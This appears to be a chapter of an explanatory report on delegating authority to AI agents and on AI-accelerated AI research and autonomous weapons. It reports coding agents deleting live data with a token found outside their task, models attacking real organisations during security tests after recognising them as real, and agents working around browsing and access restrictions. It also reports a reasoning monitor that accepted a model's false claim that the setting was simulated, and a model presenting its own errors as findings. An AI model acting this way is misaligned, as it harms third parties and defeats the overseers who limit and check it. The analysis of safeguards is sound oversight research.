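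Anthropic supports the claim with two other findings. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with a 45-minute turn, because the five hours is the time a person would need and an agent may do the same work much faster.

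If the overhang is real, people are giving up benefits that existing systems could already provide, which is a reason to delegate quickly. But a success rate of 50 per cent doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. An agent that fails may only waste some time by leaving a program unfinished, or it may ruin a business by deleting customer records. It may therefore be sensible to withhold authority that an agent would usually use well, as ExxonMobil did with two of its systems.

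The study covers one provider, and its strongest results concern programming, where people can test the output by running it. It also covers a short period, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as newcomers doubled Claude Code's user base within weeks and changed its makeup.

Newer figures show heavier use. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports average use of 20 hours per user per week, and says the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure measures how much of that work anyone checked.

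### Whether coding agents save time

People's own estimates of how much a tool helps them can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

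The tools in that trial are now several generations old. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, but many programmers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to work without AI. In early 2026, METR thought that AI was probably making programmers faster by then, but that its data could not show by how much.

*AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) points to a larger gain. It found that organisations accepted 39 per cent more changes into their software after the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default. The study measures output in ordinary work, which a trial with 16 people cannot do. But some changes are trivial and each one takes someone time to review, so the amount of useful software may not have risen by as much.

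Anthropic's internal figures also suggest improvement, but Anthropic sells the product, and the figures have no comparison group. Based on this evidence, a real gain by 2026 is likely, but its size is uncertain. Any estimate should also subtract the losses from rare failures, which a study of a few hundred tasks would probably miss.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing). Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

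The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do that it needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway, the company that hosted the data, did not restrict tokens to particular uses, so it could also delete the live database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

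When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased them too, and the most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers were missing from the database, but the payment system kept charging them.

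Crane recovered more data than he had first expected. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that the data had been restored, according to Crane and the hosting provider. The data loss was therefore reversible, but it had already disrupted the weekend.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limit has to be in the token or in the system that carries out the deletion. Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit supports the same conclusion. IMDA's distinction between autonomy and action-space also fits, because the token allowed the agent to delete live data even though nobody had authorised it to do so.

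Crane published the agent's explanation as a confession, but the record of what the agent did is more reliable, because a model's account of its earlier behaviour can be wrong. His post also gives only one side of a dispute. He blames Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, but PocketOS had stored the token where the agent could find it and kept no recent backup elsewhere. The three companies and the model's developer could each point to another's mistake, while much of the harm fell on rental firms that had no part in their decisions.

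Amazon had a similar failure. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours the previous December, after deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon said the incident was limited to one service in part of China, and blamed user error because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It then required a second person to review access to live systems. Both accounts can be true, since the agent chose to delete the environment and the engineer's permissions determined how much damage it could do.

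Nobody knows how common such failures are. In *Poll*, a post on a programming blog, Sutter describes regular reports from several industries of agents that deleted live data or caused outages. Companies have little reason to publish these cases, so a few well-known ones are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### Tests that reached real organisations

The damage at PocketOS was obvious within minutes. Other agents spent hours breaking into organisations' systems, and the AI companies responsible did not notice for months.

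On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched records of its own security tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations.

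The models had permission to attack only within an exercise, in which each had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the models connected to it. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

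The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four of its runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software repository, where 15 real systems downloaded it within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
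- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began looking. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Detection took about three months in one case and seven in another. Individual runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching at the time would have had hours to intervene.

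Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six that had entered real systems, about one in 23,500. This is a poor estimate of the danger because most of those runs may never have had a working internet connection, and the rate among those that did could be far higher. A second search covered about 481 million records. Software picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

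### From a false instruction to reckless behaviour

In July Anthropic treated the incidents as mainly an operational failure, because the models had been misinformed and their written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. It changed its view in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

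Its researchers had tested the earlier explanation by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs that the situation was real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped in the original run but carried on in most of the repeats, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

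Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they had done.

The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a false instruction can be corrected and a network disconnected, but a reckless agent may do damage wherever it has access. A separate test supports the explanation that the agent was reckless. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its security testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* attributes 15 of them to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute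 had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain what it did.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed similar incidents in August and September.

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found the first signs of internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company paused some training, and that teams it had reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a new monitor can block a dangerous action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Outside firms must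 also meet new requirements before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that the setting was simulated. An overseer that relies on an agent's account can repeat the agent's mistake, in the same way that Utah's reviewing doctors could miss a symptom the chatbot had not recorded.

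In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Both newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often they would do so in reality, though Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was false. METR is to investigate the original incidents independently, with access to records and staff.

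### A false tip to the police

Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The cases it published a month later were milder, but several came from ordinary tasks.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form indicating that it might have information about a real case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam filter limited the harm, rather than the agent or its overseers.

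Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

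AI agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force responded by demanding that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents.

In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The agent at PocketOS did the same when it met a login problem and looked for another way in. Persistence also helps make an agent useful, because programmers want it to try a second method when the first fails. The hard part is teaching it to distinguish faults it should fix from limits that somebody set on purpose.

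Anthropic says the impact was minimal, and the known cases support that. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how often Claude behaves this way. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. It says these tools blocked every case it described, but it already knew about those cases.

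### Approving, watching or limiting access

People can control an agent by approving each action, by watching it and interrupting when needed, or by restricting what it can access. The incidents allow a rough comparison of the three.

| Incident | Approving every action | Watching and interrupting | Limiting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Would have worked if the reviewer had realised that the data was live | Too slow for a nine-second deletion | A token valid only for web addresses would have blocked it |
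| Security tests | Impractical over 10 to 34 hours of work | Would have had time to work, but nobody was watching live | A closed network would have prevented all four incidents |
| False police tip | Would probably have worked | Probably too slow for a single form | Permission to read pages but not submit forms would have blocked it |

Requiring a person to approve every action leaves an agent the least autonomy, and it protects less as reviewers tire. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. At PocketOS, a tired reviewer might have assumed, as the agent did, that the volume was a test copy. Anthropic opposes any rule that would require approval of every action because, it argues, the rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That argument is sound for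 long tasks made up of small steps, though Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down.

The case against requiring human approval is much weaker for the few actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take nearly three hours. If 0.8 per cent are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, only eight need approval. The person could spend five minutes on each, or 40 minutes in total, and the agent could still take the other 992 actions without approval.

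This works only if something identifies the right eight actions. The agent at PocketOS would have been unreliable at this, since it had mistaken the deletion for a harmless one. The hosting company's system had information on which database was live, so it was in a better position to demand confirmation. Crane asks for this kind of confirmation, through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a text message to the account's owner.

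Users can watch an agent without limiting its autonomy much, and watching works well for problems that develop slowly, such as the agent misunderstanding what they want. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they do catch such problems. Only software can respond in time to fast actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By Anthropic's own assessment, this would have stopped two of the three main incidents in its security tests. That makes it useful as a second safeguard, but a company would not want to rely on it alone.

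Limiting an agent's access gives more protection relative to the autonomy lost than other safeguards do, at least when people know in advance what the task requires. A narrower token at PocketOS and a closed network in the security tests would have removed nothing the agents legitimately needed. These limits would also have held regardless of what the agent believed, how tired its user was or whether anyone was watching. But someone has to check that such limits are in place, because Anthropic and Irregular ran tests for months behind a barrier they mistakenly believed existed.

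Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more when its job is to act on other people's websites. An agent that can read pages but not submit forms could not have sent the false tip, but it also could not book a flight to Lisbon. Restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a computer, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who find this tiresome can turn the protections off altogether.

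Unlike ordinary software, a persistent agent that is blocked on one route may look for another that nobody thought to close. Several of the cases in Anthropic's October report began when Claude met a restriction and looked for a way around it. If an agent repeatedly tried to get past a limit, a safer design would end the task and alert a person, as Anthropic's new monitor does for dangerous actions. It would also keep passwords and tokens for other jobs out of the agent's reach, so the agent couldn't use them to get around a limit.

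## AI systems that do AI research

The companies that sell coding agents also use them to build new AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff gradually gave more of this work to AI. At first they wrote the code themselves, then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later they let agents edit whole files. Today agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. If this continued until a model could design and build its own successor, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

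This is rapid delegation under competition, because a company that waits for more evidence may fall behind one that doesn't.

### The feedback loop and its bottlenecks

Each model does part of the work that produces the next one. A better model does more of that work, or does it faster, so its successor arrives sooner. If the people who check the models don't speed up as well, they have less time for each advance.

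The stages that people still do limit how fast the loop can run. Suppose a new model takes 100 days: 60 for coding and running experiments, 30 for planning and 10 for safety testing. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, it takes 6 days and the whole project takes 46, so development is 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 40 days of other work, a speed-up of only 2.5. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

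1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

To go faster, people have to hand more stages to AI. If AI also does 20 of the 30 planning days ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. Safety testing still takes 10 days, so its share of the schedule rises from 10 per cent to 36. As the other stages get faster, a company under pressure gains more by shortening its safety checks or handing them to AI too.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's statement that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If half their work had been coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, output could at most have doubled. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, suggests that the rise may have been larger because people can test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. On his account, progress increased far less than the amount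 of code did, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working inside the company over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

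The main measurement uses a version of an index from Epoch AI, a research group, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

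METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Much of this is invisible outside the companies developing the models. Their unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that there was a single jump with no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see it that way.

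Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that it had accepted redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The removed material included its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details about how to speed up AI research would help its rivals. But outsiders cannot check METR's strongest evidence as they can check Waymo's crash rates, for which Waymo publishes the underlying data.

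### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

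In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it said it was plausible that it had passed that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had also found in a May review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

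On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). According to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before, that model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

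METR's margin of error is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so no measurement could have settled when the threshold was crossed. That leaves the company considerable discretion over when to declare it. Counting expected acceleration is sensible, because a warning issued only once the speed-up was certain would come late. Outside checking is also slow. METR's assessment of the mid-July models appeared 16 weeks later, and at twice the old pace, those weeks would have brought as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

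### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, calculates this in steps.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. Suppose each once contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one unit a year, better methods must contribute three for the total to reach four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate.

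Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is unchanged, progress grows with the square root of the work, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast to make progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

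Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12. This matches Cotra's estimate but is weak support for it, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Cotra's estimate also rests on a simple model, and she calls it very uncertain.

The effect could compound if better models keep speeding up the researchers, but experts disagree about how likely that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two of them about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent.

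### Choosing experiments and doing whole jobs

Research requires judging which experiments are worth running, as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment separately from coding on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

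Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A result that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Recent models therefore reach good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results has continued to double only every 14.6 months.

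Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models research problems to work on, so the test does not measure how well models choose problems themselves. They also picked tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, so the results may overstate the models' ability.

Results were much less favourable when Epoch AI tested models on whole jobs. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results against the standard for employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

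A second round in November covered six recent models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. This result slightly understates AI's abilities, because Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task that a model could usually do acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that work.

These findings are compatible because METR measured how fast scores are rising, while Epoch measured how far the work still is from an acceptable standard. A company can also move faster with models that fail Epoch's test if its staff can correct the output faster than they could do the work themselves. Across the studies, the evidence of rapid progress is strongest where a task is well defined and somebody can check the answer quickly.

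They also show a limit of METR's main measurement. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index, yet both were among the six models that fell short of its employee standard. So a high score on such an index does not mean that a model can do the work unaided. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for staged permission, which most needs good measurements when progress is fast.

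### Why developers who want to slow down keep going

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that the work of preventing harm could catch up with the models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to Constantin (2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

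Anthropic's share filing suggests why the call did not lead the company to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that the company will host evaluators but thinks the other parts of a slowdown are worthwhile only if the whole industry joins. Mowshowitz also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", meaning that its models build their successors. A company could technically give the work back to people, but if AI makes researchers about ten times as fast, it would lose most of its speed while its rivals kept theirs.

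A joint slowdown would solve that problem, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers would end up paying for worse ones. Amodei therefore wanted the government to grant an antitrust waiver so the companies could coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

Both statements soon became evidence in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint by four consumers alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), it alleges harm to people who pay for the companies' products. The case shows why lawyers might advise a company to avoid even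 a public promise to match a rival's restraint. However, the companies' models were improving faster than before, which would be unusual if they had agreed to slow development.

Others distrust the waiver because they suspect the motives of the companies requesting it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The leader stands to gain if everyone agrees to hold their positions.

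An antitrust waiver may matter less than either side suggests. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. Sharing a method for detecting a dangerous fault also restrains competition much less than agreeing when to release the next model. If the law limited every developer's pace, developers would not need a private agreement to slow down. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November, but Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that the president had resisted calls for a slowdown in September.

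### The case for continuing

Amodei himself makes the medical argument for speed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, delay would lead to preventable deaths. Still, medical researchers would keep the existing models if new ones came more slowly, and some of the delay in medicine comes from trials in patients, which faster AI research does not shorten. Slowing down would lose the extra benefit of having later models sooner, which is smaller than the whole benefit of AI.

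A harder argument to answer is Amodei's warning that if careful developers do not build the technology, authoritarian powers may have it to themselves. A slowdown limited to American companies would use up some of their lead. That is a good reason to limit how long they slow down alone and to seek a wider agreement, but it does not reduce the risks of their own models. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about the danger of an imminent intelligence explosion, agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety is likely to require a global treaty.

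Faster AI research could also mean faster safety research. One of TasteVal's subjects was making models resist hostile prompts, so the same skills apply to some safety work. But models improve fastest on tasks with quick, checkable answers, and much of safety research doesn't have such answers. A benchmark score arrives within hours, whereas Anthropic took months to notice that its models had entered real organisations' systems. If AI made capability research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, safety research would still fall further behind. Developers could test this argument by measuring the two speed-ups separately and letting an outside evaluator publish the results.

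## Weapons that choose their own targets

Armed forces face the same kind of pressure as AI companies. A country that has a person approve every strike may fear losing to an enemy whose weapons react faster, and no regulator can make both sides wait.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The US military's definition refers to "further" intervention, because a person still has to activate the weapon. After that, the weapon selects which particular object or human being to attack, and when.

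| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Picks the target, or confirms the system's choice, before it fires | A drone whose operator selects a vehicle on a screen |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches the system and can stop an attack | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| No human involvement | Launches the weapon and has no part in what it then attacks | Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them |

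Only the last two arrangements involve an autonomous weapon, but human approval can provide almost no check if the person has no time to think. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

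### What the US directive requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, and for some weapons a commander's decision to deploy them may be enough to meet the standard.

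The directive's other demands are more specific:

- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask its operator for instructions.
- Operators need training, and controls that let them understand the weapon's status and switch it off.
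- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

Supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attack do not need the senior review if they do not target people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

This is a form of staged permission, like California's permits for driverless cars. In California the regulator and the company are separate, whereas here one department develops the weapon, judges the evidence and uses the result, mostly in secret. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

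### What is known about use in war

Outsiders can rarely confirm that a weapon chose its own target. A drone can leave the same wreckage whether an operator guided it to the end or it attacked by itself, and armies and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what their weapons can do.

In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya in 2020 had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that one had killed anyone while operating alone. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the radio link. If the operator chose that target, the drone is not autonomous under the US definition.

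Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases but not widely deployed, according to a November Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their claim fits the public evidence, though they have a stake in the issue.

AI that recommends targets to people is much better documented. The US military has confirmed that it used such tools against Iran and maintains that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person marked as a militant by a system called Lavender. Israel's army disputed the account and called Lavender a database that analysts consult. If the report is right, automation bias and haste led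 officers to approve strikes almost by default and rarely reject them.

### Who would answer for a wrongful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument against these weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that recognises that enemy soldiers have surrendered but deliberately bombs them anyway, for reasons of its own. If a person did this, a court could try them for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the blame when the aircraft does it.

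The programmers would deserve blame if they had been careless. Blaming them is harder to justify if they warned the army that the aircraft might sometimes attack the wrong people and the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience will also do things its programmers could not have predicted, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

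The commander ordered the mission knowing the risk, and armies already hold officers responsible for artillery that lands in the wrong place. But a shell makes no choices, and Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft's own reasoning determines whom it kills, the less the deaths follow from the commander's order. At some point the commander would be taking the blame for a decision that we would attribute to the aircraft if it were a person.

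The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and scrapping the aircraft would not be punishment, because only something that can suffer can be punished.

Sparrow concludes that this responsibility gap makes the weapon unethical to use, since a just war requires that someone can answer for each wrongful death. The argument depends on how far the machine's choice separates the killing from the people behind it. It is strongest against a future weapon that reasons about its mission, and weaker against a present-day drone with a fixed list of target types, because people wrote the list.

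One reply relies on command responsibility. Under international criminal law, military commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that a person always decides to use the weapon, so a commander who sends it where it cannot tell civilians from fighters is breaking the law directly. This argument deals well with recklessness but works less well when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it fails in a way nobody foresaw. Human Rights Watch also objected in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that command responsibility assumes a subordinate committed a crime, but a machine cannot have criminal intent.

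Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be strictly liable for serious injuries caused by their autonomous weapons, which means a state would pay however careful it had been. A state that had to pay would have a financial reason to test its weapons thoroughly, as Digital Diagnostics has with its eye-screening software. But Sparrow's argument is about who can be blamed, and compensation doesn't settle that. Compensation could also be hard to obtain, because a family in a war zone would have to show whose weapon struck them and find a court that could hear a claim against a foreign government.

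Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller question the premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance for failure, and if one collapses despite meeting it, there may be nobody to blame. They argue that the same could hold for weapons, provided the tolerance is strict enough and civilians face less risk than they would from human soldiers. The argument is persuasive for rare accidents, but the people who agree on a bridge's tolerance also drive across it, whereas civilians in an enemy country have no say in the error rate an army accepts.

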